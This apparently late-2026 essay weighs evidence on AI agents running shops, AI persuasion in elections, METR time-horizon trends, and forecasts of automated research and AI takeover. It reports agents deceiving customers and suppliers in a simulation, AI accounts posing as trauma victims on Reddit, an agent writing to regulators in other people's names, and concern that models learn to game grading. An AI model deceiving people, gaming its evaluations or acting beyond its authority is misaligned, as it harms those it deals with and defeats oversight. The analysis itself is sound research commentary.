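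A second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

Some agents made their simulated money dishonestly. An Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes one that promised customers refunds it didn't pay and lied to suppliers. Dishonesty doesn't seem to have been necessary, since Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* reports that in a version of the simulation where several agents compete, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone. GPT-5.5 was also the model behind Mona when the café ran out of cinnamon buns.

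An agent that makes a profit in a simulation may not make one in a real shop, because the simulation supplies the customers. In Vending-Bench, each product has a usual price and rate of sales. Sales fall as the price rises and vary with the weather, season and day of the week. The agent has to serve this demand efficiently but never has to create it, whereas the shop in Cow Hollow has to give passersby a reason to come in.

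Learning from a real shop's sales is also very slow. Suppose a café makes ten sales a day, and a price rise would cut this to nine. If sales vary at random in the usual way for counts of independent events, the variance of each day's total is about equal to its average. After *n* days at each price, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between the two averages is

√(10/*n* + 9/*n*) = √(19/*n*)

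The real difference is one sale a day. For that to be twice the standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, *n* has to be 76. The café would therefore need five months to measure the effect of one price change, and by then the weather would be different and curiosity about an AI café would have faded. A developer can rerun a simulated year as often as it likes with the same rules of demand.

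The simulation also leaves out the physical building, so an agent can't send a delivery to a locked door and never has to be told that the kitchen has no stove. Singh and colleagues found that a single hidden change to a computer task lowered every model's performance, and those changes were much smaller than the difference between Vending-Bench and a real café.

### Which faults newer models fixed

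Memory has improved, but mainly through better software around the model. An agent that can look up its stock doesn't need to remember what it ordered, and Anthropic's shop did much better once it had proper records. But records help only if the agent consults them, and Luna didn't check its handbook. Mona once lost to Grzelczak at chess because, after a few moves, it could no longer remember where the pieces were. Mona presumably had no harness showing it the position every turn, unlike the models on the chess leaderboards. Memory doesn't explain every failure, however. The first Vending-Bench study found no clear link between when a model's context window filled up and when its business went wrong.

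The clearest improvement is that agents have become less gullible. The first newsroom machine gave its stock away after a long enough conversation, while the second gave in only to forged documents. Newer models were also harder to cheat in Microsoft's simulated market. However, no group as determined as the Journal's reporters has publicly tested the agents of late 2026 in a shop. Mona ran on a model released in 2026 and still trusted unsolicited emails, which suggests that the problem remained.

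It is harder to say whether the agents' initiative has improved, because they show both too little and too much of it. Luna let an employee arrive late 17 times, while Mona wrote to regulators in other people's names. Mona became more active with GPT-5.5, but much of this was asking the baristas about boxes and buns. An experienced manager knows which problems to act on, leave alone or take to someone else, and there is little sign that the newer model was better at this.

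Commercial judgment has improved least. Some of Claudius's losses came from selling below cost, and a rule requiring it to look up the cost first largely stopped this. No similar rule can show Luna what people in Cow Hollow want to buy. It can find a supplier for almost anything, but it stocked the shop with things that few people came in to buy. In June, on a day when Mona had run out of most of its food, it described its aim as a warm neighborhood café with fresh food and friendly service.

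These differences fit the explanation that AI does best where attempts take little time or money and someone can quickly check the results. A supplier either replies or does not, and a permit application is either approved or returned for changes. But it takes time to find out whether a shop has the right stock, and a bad choice ties up money in unsold goods such as candles.

### No human manager for comparison

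Nobody has given a person the same café and the same budget, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the agent caused. Many new cafés and shops lose money in their first months, when they have paid for equipment and have few regulars. A fair comparison would also need a human manager who worked only by message and telephone. That manager might well send a delivery to a locked café, but would probably ask how the staff would cook eggs before ordering them.

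Two shops with the same owner are also a very small sample. Location, rent, local competition and the first few employees could each have made the difference between a small loss and a large one. Being known as an AI experiment brings in tourists and journalists, who may buy one coffee and never return. It may also put off people who want a quick lunch or don't want to order soda by telephone.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in these stories. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose models it tests, and in September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents. Successes help to sell the platform, while odd failures, such as the shelf of rubber gloves, bring the company press coverage around the world. Its reports are still useful because they include embarrassing details, such as the nudge before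 the dismissal, and because reporters and employees have independently described many of the same problems. But press coverage favours odd incidents over routine orders that arrive on time.

The AI's fees equaled a day's sales, but this was a small sum because the café had fewer than ten purchases a day. Ten purchases at 100 kronor each would come to 1,000 kronor, or a little over $100. A human manager in Stockholm would probably cost more than that for a day's work, and the café could not have paid one either.

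## AI influence outside experiments

Even a persuasive chatbot can't change the minds of people who ignore it. Researchers can pay people to listen, but campaigns and propagandists have to attract an audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds in elections and on social media, and found almost none. His best evidence is that few people reply to AI. His argument from the 2026 US midterm results is much weaker.

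### Texting voters

Some midterm campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a campaign supplies its candidate's biography, policies and event details, and the company that runs the chatbot trains it on them. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies.

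Few voters reply to AI campaign texts. Tadepalli, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reports that one campaign heard back from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. In Wisconsin, a group supporting the liberal candidate in April's state Supreme Court election texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

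A texting campaign's reply rate depends partly on whether it counts people or messages. Vector Political, a company that specializes in AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both figures can be true if each person receives several texts. For example, if the company sent five texts each to 500,000 people, 25,000 conversations would be a reply rate of 5 percent.

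Tadepalli also says that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Vector Political gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which can take much less time. An hour of texting can also include long gaps, so neither figure shows how many voters had conversations comparable to the 14-minute ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

These reply rates are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI is, because most voters ignored a message that a person had written. Low response is also a problem for automated phone calls. In 2024 a company that made calls with an AI voice for the candidate Matt Diemer said that pickup rates were in the single digits whether the voice was human or artificial, and that most people hung up on Diemer's calls within seconds (The Star, *The year of the AI election that wasn’t*, 2024). Ordinary campaign texts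 do raise turnout, but the effect is small, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

### One reply in sixty

A simple calculation shows how much the silence matters:

average effect = effect per conversation × share of people who reply

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with an AI moved opinions on a policy by 12.9 points out of 100. If a campaign's chatbot were equally persuasive with those who replied, but only 1.7 percent of targeted voters did, it would move the average targeted voter by about 0.22 points (12.9 × 0.017).

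The table shows the same calculation for other results. The second row uses the roughly 10 points that Simon reports from the British study of 19 models, and the third uses the shift of almost four points among opposing voters in the American election experiment.

| Effect per conversation | Average effect if 1.7% reply | Average effect if 0.9% reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy, 12.9 points | 0.22 | 0.12 |
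| Policy, about 10 points | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Presidential candidate, about 4 points | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Policy, 5 to 10 months later, 1.9 points | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Points on these scales don't translate directly into votes, but even if each point meant that one voter in a hundred changed sides, 0.07 points would be only about 700 votes per million people texted. That could decide a very close race, and the texts are cheap, so a campaign might still find them worthwhile.

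The calculation assumes that people who reply resemble people who sign up for experiments. Those who reply may be easier to persuade if they are undecided and curious, or harder if they reply mainly to complain. They can also leave the conversation at any time. Campaigns publish counts of replies, but these don't show how easily the people replying are persuaded. A campaign could find out by choosing at random which voters to text, then surveying both the voters it texted and those it didn't.

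### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent heavily on advertisements made with AI in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 of these advertisements by early September, with spending of at least $80 million. Spending had reached $137 million by late October, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the final total of $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, which implies that the 2024 amount was less than about $62,000.

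Tadepalli reasons that if these ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they did about 90 percent of the spending. Instead, they lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Deck gives 90 percent as the Republican share of the ads, which may differ from their share of the spending.

An election with AI-made video ads would be poor evidence about AI persuasion even if AI had been the only new thing in it. A video can't answer a viewer's objections, and the AI that generated it may have had no part in choosing the argument. Simon reports that conversations in the British study were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single static messages. An AI-made ad mostly tests whether a campaign can produce video cheaply and whether voters like the result.

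Spending on AI-made ads was also a small share of all campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which Tadepalli cites for the $187 million, puts total ad spending in the campaign at more than $7 billion, so AI-made ads accounted for less than 2.7 percent. If they had worked as well as other ads, nobody could have seen their effect in the national result.

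A successful ad also would not necessarily make a party beat its polls. The Wesleyan researchers had found $80 million of the spending two months before the election. If those ads changed any minds in August, the September and October polls would have included the change. Only a shift too late for the last polls could appear as a polling error, and a small one would be hard to detect. If AI-made ads had gained Republicans one point that the polls missed, other causes would have had to produce a five-point error instead of a four-point one. Pollsters can reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote, and either mistake could be that large.

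Advertising money also shifted toward Democrats in Georgia's and North Carolina's Senate races, because pro-Republican spending had dropped considerably. From October 12 to 25, 93 percent of the money in Georgia and 84 percent in North Carolina supported Democrats. Texas is better evidence for Tadepalli's argument. James Talarico won the Senate race there although only a third of the late advertising money supported Democrats and he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. However, one race can't show how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes.

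The ads may even have lost Republicans votes. According to The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), Democrats mostly refused to make such ads and presented the Republican ones as proof that Republicans did not care about the truth. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which political consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried a disclaimer. But Rogelberg reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, so many viewers may not have known the videos were made with AI.

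Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have much left to try. The strategists have an interest in saying so after a defeat. Still, the election results are compatible with ads that did nothing, helped a little or backfired, and provide almost no evidence about what would have happened if millions of voters had talked with a good model.

### Foreign operations and fake accounts

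Covert propaganda is closer to a test of AI's own writing. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that in the first report, none of five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

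Propagandists face the same attention problem as campaigns. But the first report is more than two years old, so it covers models far weaker than those of late 2026. The scale also measures how widely a post spreads, which doesn't show whether it persuades the people who see it.

In Tadepalli's more recent example, the Midas Project uncovered a network of hundreds of fake accounts that opposed export controls and argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that an unknown account repeating a slogan has ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but it is an impression, and the accounts that readers easily recognize as fake are probably not the most persuasive.

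### The Reddit experiment

The best evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are talking to it comes from a University of Zurich experiment that many people think should never have happened. Researchers had AI accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly credit any comment that changes their mind, so the forum has a record of who persuades whom.

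Linch reports that the accounts, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar subjects at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do. But the tests measured different things, since contractors judged whether an argument was good and forum users reported whether it persuaded them.

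The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have shared real trauma in response to an invented story. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch agrees that the experiment was arguably unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate purposes would also lie. By Simon's definition, the experiment involved manipulation as well as persuasion. The invented biographies may partly explain the high ranking, since readers are more hesitant to dispute someone's story of being assaulted than a statistic. Their effect is hard to judge without a comparison with accounts that told the truth.

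The setting was also unusually favorable to the AI, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them and expect to read long replies. The AI had to compete with other commenters, which no experiment with paid participants required, but it did not have to find people willing to listen. The result, which came from an old model, fits the pattern in the texting figures that AI is persuasive once someone is paying attention.

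### People who start the conversation

More and more people start political conversations with AI themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to vote for mayor to help stop a candidate the voter disliked. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the City Council. The newspaper suggests that the midterms may be the first American elections in which a meaningful number of voters have used AI.

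The 1.7 percent has no counterpart here, because everyone who asks gets an answer and wants to read it. Asking for a recommendation is more like the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' study, which had a large effect, than the covert remarks, which had almost none. The assistant's answer therefore matters a good deal, even if nobody designed it to favor a side. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots presented the Republican economic case more coherently than the Democratic one. It suggested that models more easily reproduce an argument that a party makes consistently across its campaign material, official records and press coverage. The study examined the chatbots' answers, so it does not show whether they changed any votes.

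Getting people's attention is also much less of an obstacle in fraud and emotional attachment. A fraudster who contacts 100,000 people and hears from 1 percent still has 1,000 possible victims, and a handful of large payments may cover the cost of the failed attempts. An election campaign with the same reply rate would gain almost nothing. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because they are lonely is already giving it their attention. Few measurements separate the AI's influence from that of the person's circumstances. Velez and colleagues' participants came to trust their assistant only slightly more over four weeks, but they were using it as a general tool, not as a companion. AI's failure in elections is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless in these settings.

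### Between the median person and the median professional

Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, tried to weigh the experiments against the lack of visible effects, using four rough tiers of ability. The lowest tier is the median person. The second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the best people in each field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The top tier is meaningfully better than any of those people in several important ways.

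Linch's best guess is that AI falls somewhere between the first two tiers. This is consistent with an experiment in which AI beat world champion debaters, because Linch is rating a much broader ability. It includes getting attention, building relationships, shaping what large groups believe and deceiving people, as well as arguing well in a chat window.

The experiments suggest rating AI persuasion at or above the professional level. Linch gives them less weight because they are contrived, and because an AI that persuasive in general should have had more influence and been more visible by now. Linch is moderately uncertain about this and allows for some notable exceptions.

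Influence depends on use as well as ability, which weakens the case for Linch's rating. If campaigns use AI mainly for videos and short texts, its small effect on elections mostly reflects those choices. However, the ability Linch wants to rate includes finding an audience, and AI has done poorly at that. The agents running Andon Labs' shop and café, for example, found suppliers much more easily than customers. The rating seems reasonable for persuasion in this broad sense, but it would be far too low for persuasion in a conversation that somebody has agreed to have.

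Tadepalli also suggests that people willing to take part in an experiment probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This explanation fits the evidence less well, because GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief among committed conspiracy theorists, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI's lead over people was largest among participants who began fairly opposed to the policy.

### What observers could have missed

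Successful manipulation might leave no evidence. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and it can't see those that run on other companies' models or on models anyone can download. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so those it reports are probably clumsier than average. The Reddit accounts had the success they did because other users thought they were people.

This objection is strongest for small effects. A four-point polling error would hide a covert campaign that moved one voter in a hundred. An AI that could change most people's minds on important subjects would be much harder to hide, because somebody would notice opinions changing quickly for no obvious reason. Stealth also restricts how an AI can argue, since Velez and colleagues' covert assistant had to keep its arguments short and infrequent.

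Better evidence supports the idea that campaigns have not used AI at its most persuasive. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, told Wisconsin Public Radio that its software differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies only on data from the group that hired the company. Convos also told NPR that long political texts are outdated, and it recommends that chatbots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question.

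These choices make sense for reaching voters on their phones, but they rule out the long, fact-filled replies that gave AI its lead over debaters in the experiments. Campaigns have reasons to keep the limits. Nathan Rifkin, whose company does texting for progressive groups, told NPR that voters can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. Removing the limits might persuade more of the people who reply. But if no more people replied, even doubling the effect of each conversation to 25.8 points would raise the average effect to only 0.44 points, by the calculation above.

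## What forecasters infer about the next few years

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from the same results. Some expect AI's weakness in research, shops and political campaigns to fade, as its weakness at unfamiliar puzzles largely did in about six months. Others think success on checkable tasks is poor evidence about open-ended ones. Still others think the weakness hardly matters, because AI already speeds up AI research and may soon help to build systems that don't have it. Much of the argument concerns one chart, in which the research group METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete.

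### Measuring tasks by their length

METR rates a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their success to the human time. The curve amounts to

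successes ÷ failures = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's "time horizon", and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish faster. An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so something besides length must have affected the results. The human times come from people who are as new to the project as a freelancer on the first day.

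Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because models had solved nearly all of the tasks and the human times for the longest ones were mostly guesses. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

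A November update to METR's time horizon plot added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In the results, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

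A doubling doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

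METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with clear instructions and a program can grade most of them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when they are graded on the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so the same model could have a horizon of days at one job and minutes at another.

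### Weaknesses that disappear once somebody tests for them

The best standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. Someone who expects similar progress in open-ended and social work must assume that AI quickly overcomes a weakness once a good test for it exists, and that such work differs from puzzle games mainly in lacking a good test. If both assumptions hold, AI will overcome its weaknesses in this work soon after somebody builds a good test for them.

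Past forecasts support the first premise. Before launching its games, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI at learning them, and was wrong within six months. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

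Another forecast concerned tasks that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team that made the Think Fast test suite predicted that time horizons on these tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Astra also improved greatly on the suite's puzzles and on its version of the Sally-Anne test of false beliefs.

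The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, because developers were devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share was already large. METR's November update still describes rapid improvement, but the forecast also covers 2027.

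All of these forecasts concern tasks with definite answers, so their record is little evidence for or against the second premise. METR's update has better evidence. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet it rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar." Both findings can be true if a model can clear the bar without producing useful designs. The models did improve at this open-ended task, but much more slowly than at ARC-AGI-3.

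A test also doesn't help much if models can do well on it without doing the real job better. Vending-Bench has scored agents on simulated shopkeeping since early 2025. Agents have learned to make money in the simulation, but the café in Stockholm still makes a loss. A score can even make things worse. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, worries that training rewards high marks more than real help and that models are learning to game the grading. Graders of open-ended work are easier to fool than a proof checker.

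Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work could show whether the second premise is right. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. If benchmark scores keep rising at the old pace for two more years and the best models still fall well short at the end of 2027, the lack of a test was not the main obstacle.

### The growing chasm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and that AI has improved rapidly at these. But when agents had to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. They see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. If they are right, forecasts based on easily verified tasks will overestimate progress on open-ended research.

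The usual explanation is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where success is quick to check. AI could still improve at open-ended work, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The weakest part of their argument is the claim that the gap is growing. Showing growth requires measuring both sides at least twice, and the rejected papers are a single measurement from the summer of 2026. METR's comparison over a year found improvement on open-ended tasks too. There is also no common scale for comparing a rejected paper with a proof. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models, which should help. If reviewers began accepting the agents' papers about as often as human ones, the gap would be closing.

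*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers more direct evidence of growth, using data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. METR hasn't measured the newest models, so forecasters estimate their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the best models of September 1, this method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about nine minutes). When the estimates compared are for the same models, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

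OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result. They are 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. If these rates follow METR's curve and the typical tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, *b* is about 0.66. The 50 percent horizon is then about 2.2 hours, and the 80 percent horizon is about 16 minutes.

The 80 percent horizon is so short partly because success in this data hardly depends on task length, and agents fail at many short tasks too. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, as critics have told Naam. If 15 percent of all the tasks could not be done as assigned, an agent would have to complete about 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85), and no agent could reach 90 percent.

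Naam also argues that real work is falling further behind the forecasts, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than they predicted. The horizon grew faster at lower levels of reliability. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded 23 percent of the time on tasks of two to four hours, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. This means the horizon at that level more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. These figures show rapid progress for employers who can discard failed attempts, but little for those who need the work done right the first time. Neither trend is certain, because OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

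### Persuasion as a test case

Open-ended tasks, which Tadepalli calls "fuzzy", are hard to evaluate, so people rarely know whether a good test result carries over to real life. He looks at persuasion because researchers have measured it in experiments and elections provide a real-world comparison. AI beat the experts in the experiments, but he finds almost no effect outside them. He thinks we can use this to judge whether progress will extend to other fuzzy work, such as AI research.

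In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Whether he was right depends on what counts as persuasion. By June 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in conversations with paid participants, which arguably fits his prediction. But Linch counts building relationships and getting attention as part of persuasion, and rates AI below the median professional. By that standard, AI solved famous problems in mathematics before it became good at persuasion.

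The comparison with research has a weakness. AI campaigns fail mainly because voters don't reply, but an AI doing research inside a company has an employer that wants to see the results.

A better version of the argument is that the tests skip the hardest step. A persuasion experiment starts once somebody has agreed to listen, but getting people to listen is the hardest part of a real campaign. Most research benchmarks likewise start after somebody has chosen the problem and decided what would count as solving it. When METR left that part to the models by asking them to design evaluations, the models did badly. Tadepalli's comparison therefore gives good reason to distrust tests that skip the hardest step, but much less reason to expect AI to keep failing at it.

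If a campaign let an unrestricted frontier model contact a random half of its voters, and that half shifted by several points on average, including those who never replied, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### Letting AI do the research

The gap might also stop mattering before anyone closes it directly. The argument has three premises:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and AI is already good enough at these to speed it up.
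2. Faster research will soon produce much more capable systems.
3. Those systems will either be good at open-ended and social work or be dangerous without it.

If all three are true, AI's present trouble with shops and research papers need not delay either danger or upheaval.

The main evidence for the first premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

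Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". The doubling is also based partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks. Its scores may rise twice as fast while performance on open-ended work improves at the old rate.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts largely because of METR's assessment. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar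 work before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report for themselves gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

In August the same model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong. They may be right, but such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the estimate of the speedup, especially since most of the evidence for it is secret.

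Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace an entire research staff before March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may prefer a date it can beat.

The strongest objection is that AI research is partly open-ended, so AI's weakness at open-ended work could hold back the research meant to fix it. In a typical scenario from the restricted model, AI's research taste already matched the median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with two rejected papers and a set of evaluation designs that METR's staff could not use. But AI may not need good taste where experiments are cheap enough for it to run many more of them than people can.

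### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's forecast relies on the same possibility. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but hopes it is lower because governments may intervene.

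Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Asked about the coming year in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he said the risk of AI takeover was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence if development did not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now" until they can protect their models and methods from theft.

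Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If it could learn from the world quickly, it would not need years of experience first, so the café's failure offers little reassurance. Some models worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, which is some evidence that AI can learn this quickly. But those games gave clear feedback within minutes, which real organizations seldom do.

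Social skill may also matter less for danger than for ordinary work. A system that breaks into computers doesn't need to win a regular customer's trust, and Claude models have already entered real companies' systems by mistake during tests. Economic upheaval, by contrast, requires employers, regulators and customers to change what they do. Kapoor and colleagues point to medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions, and they expect human and organizational change to determine how fast the economy changes. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled, and slow adoption could explain part of the slowdown.

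Christiano's warning is much harder to test than the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who will be wrong if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone considers Christiano's 10 percent risk for the next year and a skeptic's 1 percent equally credible. A year without a takeover would lower the credibility of Christiano's figure only from 50 to about 48 percent:

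0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence is easier to test. If a skeptic puts the chance at 2 percent, someone who starts out equally confident in the two estimates would have 50 percent confidence in Christiano's. That would fall to about 40 percent if development continued at full speed for a year without producing superintelligence. A speed-up that stayed near a factor of two while companies used far more AI labor would be stronger evidence against both forecasts, because it would suggest that AI can't yet do the parts of research that hold progress back.
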